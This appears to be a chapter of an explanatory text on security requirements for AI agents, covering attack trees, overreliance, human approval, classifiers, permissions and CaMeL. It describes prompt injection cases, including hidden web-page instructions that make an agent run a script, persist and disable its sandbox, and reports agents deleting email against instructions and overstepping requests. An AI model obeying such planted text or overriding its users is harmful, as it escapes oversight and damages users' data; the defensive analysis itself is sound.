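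### Several moderate routes

Taking the easiest route within an objective can understate the risk when there are several routes of similar difficulty. MATRA doesn't attach probabilities to its levels, but *strideSEA* (2025), another method that uses attack trees, sets Low, Moderate and High at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in its experiments. With those values, the chance that at least one of several independent Moderate routes succeeds is:

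- 50% for one route
- 75% for two
- 94% for four.

Under MATRA's rule, the objective is Moderate in all three cases, although four routes together are more likely to succeed than a single High one.

The rule for combining objectives errs in the other direction and overstates the likelihood. If an attack needs two independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 25% of the time, but the rule takes the lower of the two values and gives 50%. The two errors don't reliably cancel out. A scenario with two objectives and one Moderate route to each has a 25% chance of success, and one with four Moderate routes to each has an 88% chance, but MATRA gives both the same likelihood.

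The rule is exact when the routes succeed or fail together. A planted instruction in an email and another on a web page are both indirect prompt injections, so a model that resists one may well resist the other. Sending stolen data by email and hiding it in an image URL depend on different software, so it is more reasonable to treat their chances of success as independent.

None of this changes the data theft score under the booking platform's default settings, because that likelihood is already High. It matters more after the developer adds controls. If she reduces four routes out from High to Moderate, the tree will show an improvement even though the attacker is still very likely to find one that works. She should record the number of remaining routes next to the score.

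Other methods combine the steps differently. *ATAG* (2025), which covers applications with several agents, multiplies the scores along an attack path instead of taking the lowest. It also uses attack success rates in each agent's risk score, where MATRA uses an analyst's rating. *ATM* (2023) provides a formal language for querying trees with probabilities, costs and times, for example to check whether any attack can reach a satellite ground station's database for less than 20 units of cost. These methods can distinguish cases that MATRA treats as identical, but they need numbers that a small company may not have, and guessing them would make the results look more precise without making them more accurate.

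### How much depends on the analyst

Every score in the booking platform case comes from someone's judgement of impact, skill and residual success. The tables help another analyst inspect those judgements and find doubtful ones, such as the impact rating for an accidental update, but they can't show whether the judgements are right. The fall from 9 to 3 is a change in the designers' ratings, not in the number of successful attacks on a running system.

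Other work on OpenClaw supports some of the MATRA ratings and justifies taking injection through web pages seriously. MITRE (2026) investigated security incidents involving the agent and described a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, whose researchers hid instructions in a web page that made the agent run a script without asking the user. The script then added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands.

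The same demonstration casts doubt on the designers' decision to give only poisoned memory a Moderate impact rating. Similar lasting instructions gave HiddenLayer's researchers continuing control of the agent, which could lead to any of the other harms. The demonstration also casts doubt on listing a change to the agent's security settings as a separate scenario. MITRE describes how an attacker who has compromised OpenClaw could change its configuration to remove the user's confirmation and escape the sandbox. Any score that relies on a sandbox or a confirmation step should therefore account for how an attacker could turn it off.

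An analyst can also remove a threat before scoring begins. MATRA lists the conversation history as an asset but marks its confidentiality as not applicable to this deployment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis* rates leakage of message history as High severity, because the agent stores full conversations on disk and keeps them indefinitely by default. The booking platform's conversations may include customers' support requests, so excluding their confidentiality is hard to justify. Comparing the two analyses took only a few minutes. A team with two analysts could rate the same scenarios independently and discuss only the differences.

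Attack trees also take time and expertise. *ThreatForest* describes a choice between analysing a few systems carefully by hand and covering every system and release. Its software generates trees from a product's source code, and a panel rated their quality between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the software matched the steps to known attack techniques by how similar their descriptions were, the rating was only 0.29. An analyst could use such trees as drafts, but would need to check the routes before scoring them.

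After ranking its scenarios, a team still needs to connect each branch to a control. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* labels every node with a risk from an OWASP list for agents and uses that label to find the matching requirements in AIUC-1, a certification standard. It identifies eight gaps in the standard where the attack tree itself has to justify the control. MATRA instead focuses on controls that act where the harm would happen, such as a read-only database account or limits on outgoing messages. This produces specific advice for the booking platform, but may make it harder for a customer or auditor to compare the platform with other products.

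The demonstration covers one agent in one invented business, and the people who designed the method also assigned the ratings. A product with several agents would have longer chains, and the person approving an action in one part might not know what happened in another. The two objectives the designers set per scenario could be too few for such a product. Nobody has reported whether independent analysts would draw similar trees for the same product, or whether the routes they rated High would succeed more often in an actual attack than those they rated Low.

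## Requirements for the interface

Some routes to harm end with a person's decision. The developer of the booking platform might confirm a database change without noticing that it cancels paid bookings. A patient at the clinic might believe a wrong answer about fasting, or ask a booking assistant for medical advice it was not meant to give. What these people do depends partly on what the screen shows them, so the interface belongs in the threat model along with the database and the payment system. A use-context record lists likely misunderstandings, but developers in the 2026 field study rated all three methods lowest on threats that involve people. An analyst who relies on those methods alone may not write any interface requirements.

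### Overreliance and reasonable trust

Researchers usually define overreliance by its result. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026), for example, uses the term for people wrongly trusting or following an AI system's advice. An experimenter who knows the right answers can count such cases, but the count doesn't show whether anyone was careless. Trust is reasonable when a person has no particular reason to doubt an answer, or when checking it would be more trouble than a mistake. A patient who believes the clinic's assistant about Tuesday's opening hours is being reasonable even if the assistant is wrong. A receptionist who sends a referral letter without comparing it with the patient's notes is trusting too much, even if that letter happens to be correct.

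The clinic wants fewer patients to accept wrong answers, but it also wants them to accept right ones. A warning that made patients ignore all of the assistant's answers would end overreliance but make the assistant useless. A user test therefore has to measure how often patients accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones.

### From a wrong answer to a requirement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out claims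 after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38 and applied within a week, but Air Canada would not pay.

An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The company argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. An experimenter would have counted Moffatt's decision as overreliance, but the tribunal found it reasonable. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model, but the design problem is the same either way.

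A team can turn such a threat into a requirement by writing down the threat, the decision the user has to make, the information she needs to make it, the design measure that supplies that information, and a test with users. The table shows these items for the airline and for a clinic receptionist who approves refunds. Software can already stop the clinic's assistant from sending a refund to the wrong card, so the receptionist's example concerns a decision that requires judgement.

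| | Airline assistant | Clinic's refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | It tells a customer that she can claim a reduced fare after travelling, but the policy forbids this | It accepts an invented emergency and prepares a refund that the policy doesn't allow |
| User's decision | Whether to buy a full-price ticket now | Whether to send the money |
| Information needed | The rule on late claims, before she pays | The patient's reason, any evidence for it, and the time of the cancellation |
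| Design measure | Show the policy's own sentence beside the answer and again on the payment page | Show the claim and the booking record side by side |
| Test with users | Give some participants a wrong answer and count how many buy; give others a right answer and count how many reject it | Mix false claims with genuine ones over a whole morning; count wrong approvals and wrong refusals |

The test also needs a pass mark. Suppose the airline requires that fewer than 10% of customers buy a ticket because of a wrong answer. If the true rate were 10%, the chance that all 29 participants in a test would avoid the mistake would be 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 5%. If none of the 29 makes it, the airline therefore has reasonable evidence that it has met its target. If one participant makes it, the airline needs 46 participants in total for the same confidence.

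The team should record what participants do as well as how confident they feel, because a survey of confidence alone can make a product look much safer than it is. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions but fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

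### Showing sources and signalling uncertainty

Air Canada's chatbot linked to a source that contradicted its answer, but Moffatt had no reason to expect a contradiction. A link protects readers only if they open it, understand the page and notice any contradiction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that people treat the presence of a source as a sign of credibility, and cites an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on links.

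Checking citations seems to affect how much people trust an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, although sceptical people may check more often. When participants checked citations that the experimenters had chosen at random, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. This is a good reason to show the relevant sentence from the source beside the answer, so that users can see it without clicking.

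Microsoft recommends signalling uncertainty in products that support important decisions because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, readers take plain statements as confident ones. But a signal helps only if the model is less certain when it is wrong, and if users interpret the signal correctly. The first condition is often not met. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which models answering in English were less accurate when they used words that express certainty.

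The second condition is also doubtful. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine with a confidence indicator, a source indicator or neither. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured opinions of the chatbot, so it can't show whether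 an indicator would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured how showing a model's uncertainty affects people's decisions. The 192 participants saw eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the individual words the model was least sure of. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. The scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the formats reliably improved participants' accuracy. The researchers deliberately used ordinary uncertainty estimates, which are often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

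An uncertainty signal is the wrong measure for the airline because it would leave the customer to guess at a rule that the company has already written down. It might be more useful in the clinic's drafting aid, for example to mark sentences that the patient's notes don't support. The clinic would need to test whether staff then read the unmarked sentences less carefully.

### Previews and undo

A preview shows what an agent is about to do but leaves the user to work out the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside. The clinic's preview should therefore read "Refund £40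 to the card that paid the deposit" instead of naming a software function.

Clear displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of an agent that browses the web. In the first, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy.

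Undo works only if someone notices the mistake while it is still reversible. A free-cancellation period would not have helped Moffatt, who learned the real policy only after flying to Toronto. The clinic could hold each refund for a day before sending it, but this would help only if somebody checked the list of waiting refunds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when recovery is difficult.

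### Does human approval make an action safe?

Microsoft recommends human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. It is tempting to conclude that an action is safe once a person has approved it, but that argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has to ask before it acts.
2. The person pays attention to the request.
3. She understands what the action will do.
4. She has enough time to check it.
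5. If she refuses, the action does not happen.

If each premise held nine times in ten whenever the earlier ones held, the approval step would stop only 59% of harmful actions.

**Asking and refusing.** Whether an agent asks before acting and stops when refused depends on software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Users also turn confirmation prompts off. In the study of mishandled files, 80 reports involved automatic approval. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

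**Attention.** Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. The experimenters replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

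Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting her own files. Even so, a real user would have to be several times as alert for the approval step to be reliable.

People don't seem to stay alert for long after a visible failure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Those numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

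**Understanding.** Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these. Some may have been welcome, since nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but the figure is still 32% without that call. The prompts described each action in plain language, so obscure commands can't explain the result. People may have understood what the assistant would do without considering whether the task needed it.

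**Time.** In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though fixing the code probably accounts for some of the difference. If a receptionist needs two minutes to check a claimed emergency and receives 60 a day, the clinic has to give her two hours a day for these checks. Otherwise the fourth premise fails, however good the prompt is.

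Approval still stops some harmful actions, so it is worth having. But an analyst shouldn't rate a harmful step as unlikely to succeed just because somebody has to approve it. This applies to the booking platform, where MATRA suggests having a person confirm each database change. The clinic also can't assume that a receptionist's approval removes most of its payment threats until it has tested how she responds to false claims.

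### Fewer confirmations, better placed

Defenders of human approval can reply that current products ask for it too often and at the wrong moments. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for choosing when to ask. The model estimates the chance that each step of a task is correct, and the time a person needs to confirm the work so far, find an error and have the agent redo the steps after it. It places confirmations where they minimise the expected total time. If the agent gets each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time, it has only a 34% chance of finishing without an error, so waiting until the end to check often means redoing a lot of work.

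In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with late errors took slightly longer.

This is good evidence that well-timed checks can save work, but weaker evidence about safety. The model assumes that people can tell a correct result from an incorrect one, which is the main point in dispute. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had much more reason to look for one than a receptionist who sees one false claim a month.

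Anthropic's data offer some support for asking users about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading it. Products can also ask less often by confining the agent to a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduces prompts by 84%, but notes that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

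Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People still allowed those seven actions 46% of the time. Another group wrote its own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. Most of the rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked about one of the seven actions, people allowed it 67% of the time. Yan added people to that group after the random assignment had ended, so this figure is less reliable. Anthropic's testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts.

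Designers therefore have to improve the question put to the reviewer as well as where it appears in the process. The clinic could let software pay ordinary refunds that meet the policy and consult the receptionist only about claimed emergencies, where her judgement adds something. The screen could require her to identify the evidence that supports the claim instead of offering a button marked "Approve". Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer. The clinic would still need to include false claims in her normal work and count how many she pays. If she pays too many, it should limit the amount the assistant can refund instead of adding another warning.

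## Requirements for guardrails and permissions

A limit on refunds still protects the clinic when the receptionist is tired and an attacker has taken control of the model. As a permission, the limit removes an ability, so nobody has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. Many guardrails instead estimate whether a message, reply or proposed action is harmful, and the estimate is sometimes wrong.

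The clinic's developers can tell which kind of control they have by asking whether it would still work if an attacker could make the model write anything. A payment system that never refunds more than the deposit would still work, but a filter for suspicious refund requests would work only if it recognised the attacker's request.

### Choosing a control for each threat

The choice between permissions and guardrails depends on what the harm requires. If it requires a tool or some data, the developers can often remove or narrow that access. If the words themselves are harmful, there is no access to remove, so a guardrail has to judge the words.

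| Threat | Control | Where it acts | When it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends a refund to an attacker's card | Permission: refunds go only to the card that paid | Payment system | Pay nothing and alert a receptionist |
| The assistant shows one patient another's appointments | Permission: a conversation can read only the records of the patient who logged in | Database | Return no records |
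| The assistant wrongly tells a patient that she can eat before an operation | Guardrail: a classifier for medical advice | Between the model's reply and the patient's screen | Withhold the reply and give the nurse's number |
| A patient's email contains instructions for the drafting aid | Guardrail: a classifier for planted instructions | Before the model reads the email | Warn the receptionist and continue |

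The result of a permission check is uncertain only when information is missing, such as who has logged in. Refusing is then usually right, because the patient can phone instead. A classifier produces a score, so its result is always somewhat uncertain. Somebody has to choose the score at which it acts and what happens next.

Anthropic's coding agent has an auto mode that replaces most permission prompts. If a web page seems to contain planted instructions, the agent receives a warning and carries on. If a classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the process stops if nobody is there. Letting the agent retry makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts, so retries need a limit.

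### Classifiers and marked text

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An input classifier is applied to the text that goes into the main model, and an output classifier to the text that comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifier checks each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a harmful reply can look harmless by itself.

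Running a capable classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computing, so the researchers put a check that needs less in front of it. This check reuses numbers the main model has already computed while writing, and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user. Together with other improvements, this arrangement cut the computing needed to about a fortieth of what a single classifier of this kind had used.

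Marking or encoding untrusted text is an easy way to help the model distinguish it from instructions, but it is unreliable. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, *AgentSys* (2026) reported that marking scored 60% for usefulness and 65% for security. A detector that screened for injections scored 93% for security but only 41% for usefulness.

### Least privilege, allow-lists and isolation

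Least privilege means giving each part of a product only the access its task needs. The refund assistant, for example, needs to request a refund for one booking, so it should not have a database account that can change any record.

An allow-list names the permitted tools, recipients or websites, and the software refuses everything else. If the developers forget an entry, someone complains and they add it, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden things lets through something that should be blocked, and may go unnoticed. Allow-lists tend to become more permissive over time, though, because broad rules save people trouble. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules to approve commands automatically, and that many of these rules would let the agent run almost anything. The agent's auto mode suspends these broad rules.

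Isolation limits what a successful attack can reach. A sandbox isolates software, and developers can isolate text in a similar way. Willison describes an agent that looks for invoices by giving each file to a separate sub-agent, which can answer only yes or no. Instructions hidden in a file might produce a wrong answer about that file, but they can't reach the main agent.

### Meta's Rule of Two

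Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this reasoning to a whole agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them. Its developers could let it read only emails from trusted senders (removing A), give it no access to private data (removing B), or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient before it is sent (removing C).

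The clinic's refund assistant has all three properties, and it can't work without reading patients' messages. The developers could limit it to the patient's own records and to one fixed refund. Meta's examples treat a tightly restricted ability as absent, but Meta doesn't define how tight the restriction must be, so two analysts could classify this assistant differently. If the developers rely on human approval instead, the weaknesses of confirmation requests still apply.

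The drafting aid has only A and B, so it satisfies the rule, but the rule does not reduce its worst threat, a referral letter that omits a penicillin allergy. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a meeting reminder.

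1. A privileged model reads only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because anyone could have written it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from the email.
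5. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, she has to approve it.

Instructions planted in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received them. They can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the fifth step is necessary. Willison's 2023 design separated the two models but did not track where each value came from, so it lacked this check.

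Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, rank sources from most to least trusted and give each computed value the rank of its least trusted ingredient. If *z* depends on *x* and *y*, and a higher number means less trust, then

label(*z*) = max(label(*x*), label(*y*)).

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' policies forbids sending money if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. This policy would suit the refund assistant, which should take amounts from the payment records and never from a patient's message. Nikolaou and colleagues check such policies against the program before it runs, so an agent doesn't start a task whose last step is forbidden. Their method sometimes rejects safe programs because it considers paths through a loop that can't occur.

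### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original result, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text with CaMeL.

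Later tests found much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL that stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with published weights, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 59% to 25%. Many of these models struggled to write a program that would run, and the worst failed in 68% of attempts.

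CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The test left out the policies in the fifth step. These can only block additional actions, so the complete system would probably reduce completion further.

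This drawback should partly disappear as models get better at writing programs. But CaMeL's planning model also has to produce its plan before it receives any data, and some requests don't allow that. If a receptionist asks an assistant to deal with the morning's emails, the emails determine what needs doing. *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that defences of this type need a clean specification of the agent's intended actions.

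### Should permissions carry the main load?

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, argue that limits on what an agent can do are more effective than attempts to detect injections. Their case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can rule out prompt injection.
2. A hijacked model can do only what its permissions allow.
3. Developers should therefore rely mainly on limiting permissions.

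**Ruling out injection.** Tests against attackers who adapt to a defence support the first premise. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attackers beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the twelve had originally let almost no attacks through. Repeated attempts also help attackers, who succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

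Newer models are harder to attack. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. However, the attackers had tuned their attacks to an older model, so the test did not measure how well the new models resist attacks adapted to them. The premise still holds, because it requires only that injection remains possible, but it matters less for a product in which one successful injection would do little damage.

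**Staying within permissions.** The second premise is true almost by definition if software enforces the permission every time. It also holds for accidents. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation must still work when agents are mistaken or misaligned. Developers can test the permissions without fooling a model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes inserting the attacker's command directly, as if the model had already obeyed, to see whether the permissions stop it.

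Permissions are less reassuring when the model writes them. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, which has the agent's own model write a policy for each request. The policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models and blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes the agents attempted under attack. Larger models in the same family did not do better. Their alternative, CapLite, uses ordinary code to derive the policy from the tool descriptions. It allows a change only if the user's request states whom and what the change affects, and none of the 13,935 attacks against it succeeded.

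Permissions can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect each of three agents separately, then asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The coordinating agent included text planted in a database in its instructions to the last agent. The last agent treated those instructions as coming from its user and emailed the summary to an outsider as well. Sending data and instructions through separate channels prevented this in all their tests.

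An attacker may not need to exceed an agent's permissions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted false data instead of instructions succeeded in 23.1% of trials against CaMeL, even with its policies switched on.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the restricted product is still worth using. CapLite completed 29% of tasks under attack, compared with 50% for the undefended agents. A clinic might accept that drop in completed tasks for payments but not for letters. The refund assistant is easier to restrict than a general agent, because patients lose nothing when ordinary code chooses the card and the amount.

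The evidence for permissions also comes from weaker tests than the evidence against classifiers. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most permission systems against fixed sets of attacks, the method that once made the twelve broken defences look strong. When they tested Progent with a small model, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack designed to defeat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one attack template, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

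Developers should rely mainly on permissions where a tool could cause severe harm and they can describe its legitimate use precisely. Permissions do little to prevent harm from what a model says.

### The case for classifiers

An assistant can cause harm through its answer alone, without calling a tool. AgentDojo includes one attack that aims only to put a sentence in the agent's final answer, and CapLite does not protect against it. In the clinic's threat of wrong advice about fasting, the harm also comes from the answer itself, so removing the assistant's access to the payment system would not make the advice safer.

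Classifiers also preserve abilities that users want. A coding agent that can't run commands is of little use, but a classifier can let it run ordinary commands and stop some of the dangerous ones.

Classifiers work best when the harmful content is a recognisable subject, such as weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of conversations. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. At the newer system's rate, a clinic with 100 conversations a day would average one flag every 20 days.

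In more than 1,700 hours of organised testing, nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. This is a strong result, although it comes from the company that makes the system. Experts outside that testing did find such methods for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Planted instructions are harder to recognise because they can be about anything. "Cancel my appointment" is a normal request from the patient who booked it, but an attack when hidden in someone else's email. A patient who writes "ignore my last message" is harmless but sounds like an attacker. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors blocked harmless text because it contained words associated with attacks.

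Training a detector to catch more attacks can also make it raise many more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on the attacks used in its tests. Attack success rates on two web agents fell from 91.5% and 87.0% to zero, but the false-alarm rate on harmless pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem because attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one email in 1,000 contains an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails raises about ten false alarms for every attack.

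Auto mode's main classifier judges the agent's actions by reading the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't read web pages or the agent's explanations, so text in those can't influence it directly. Its first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones that the agent had attempted in real sessions. Adding a second, more careful stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The sample had only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

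Outside testers have reported both better and worse figures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the classifier with artificial cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the testers deliberately chose borderline requests, where even a person might be unsure what the user had authorised.

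A classifier with a 7% miss rate is useful for a programmer who can restore her files from a backup, but it protects the clinic's bank account poorly, because an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 77% chance of getting at least one past it.

Some content checks can follow fixed rules instead of making estimates. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to protect secrets from an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it. Such code has an easier task than most classifiers because developers know in advance which secrets it should look for. The clinic could use it to keep passwords out of replies, but not to catch bad medical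 advice.

### A sample requirement

For the refund assistant, the developers can put the main protection in the payment system and have a person handle the difficult cases. The clinic's managers should choose the figures in the last row, because they are deciding how much inconvenience to patients is acceptable in return for the protection.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Threat | A false claim or a planted instruction leads the model to request a refund to the wrong card, for too much money, or for a booking already refunded |
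| Enforcement point | The payment system, which the model cannot change. The model supplies only a booking number. The payment system confirms that the booking belongs to the logged-in patient, looks up the card and the deposit, applies the refund policy, and pays each booking once at most |
| Failure behaviour | If any check fails or cannot finish, no money moves. The request goes to a receptionist, and the patient learns that a person will decide by the end of the next working day. Claimed emergencies always go to a receptionist. After three failed requests in a conversation, the assistant can make no more |
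| Acceptable cost to legitimate users | Of patients whose refunds meet the ordinary policy, no more than 2% have to wait for a receptionist, and none receives a final refusal without a person looking at the case |

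## Requirements for model evaluation

The clinic's payment system can limit each refund to one deposit and one card, but the developers still have to choose a model and find out how often the finished assistant fails. A model evaluation tests the model by itself, while a system evaluation tests the whole product, including its tools, permissions and guardrails. AI companies describe their tests of a new model in a system card. These tests are mostly model evaluations, so a developer has to work out what the results mean for her own product.

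### What each kind of test measures

Model evaluations can measure capability, propensity or robustness. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Question | Example |
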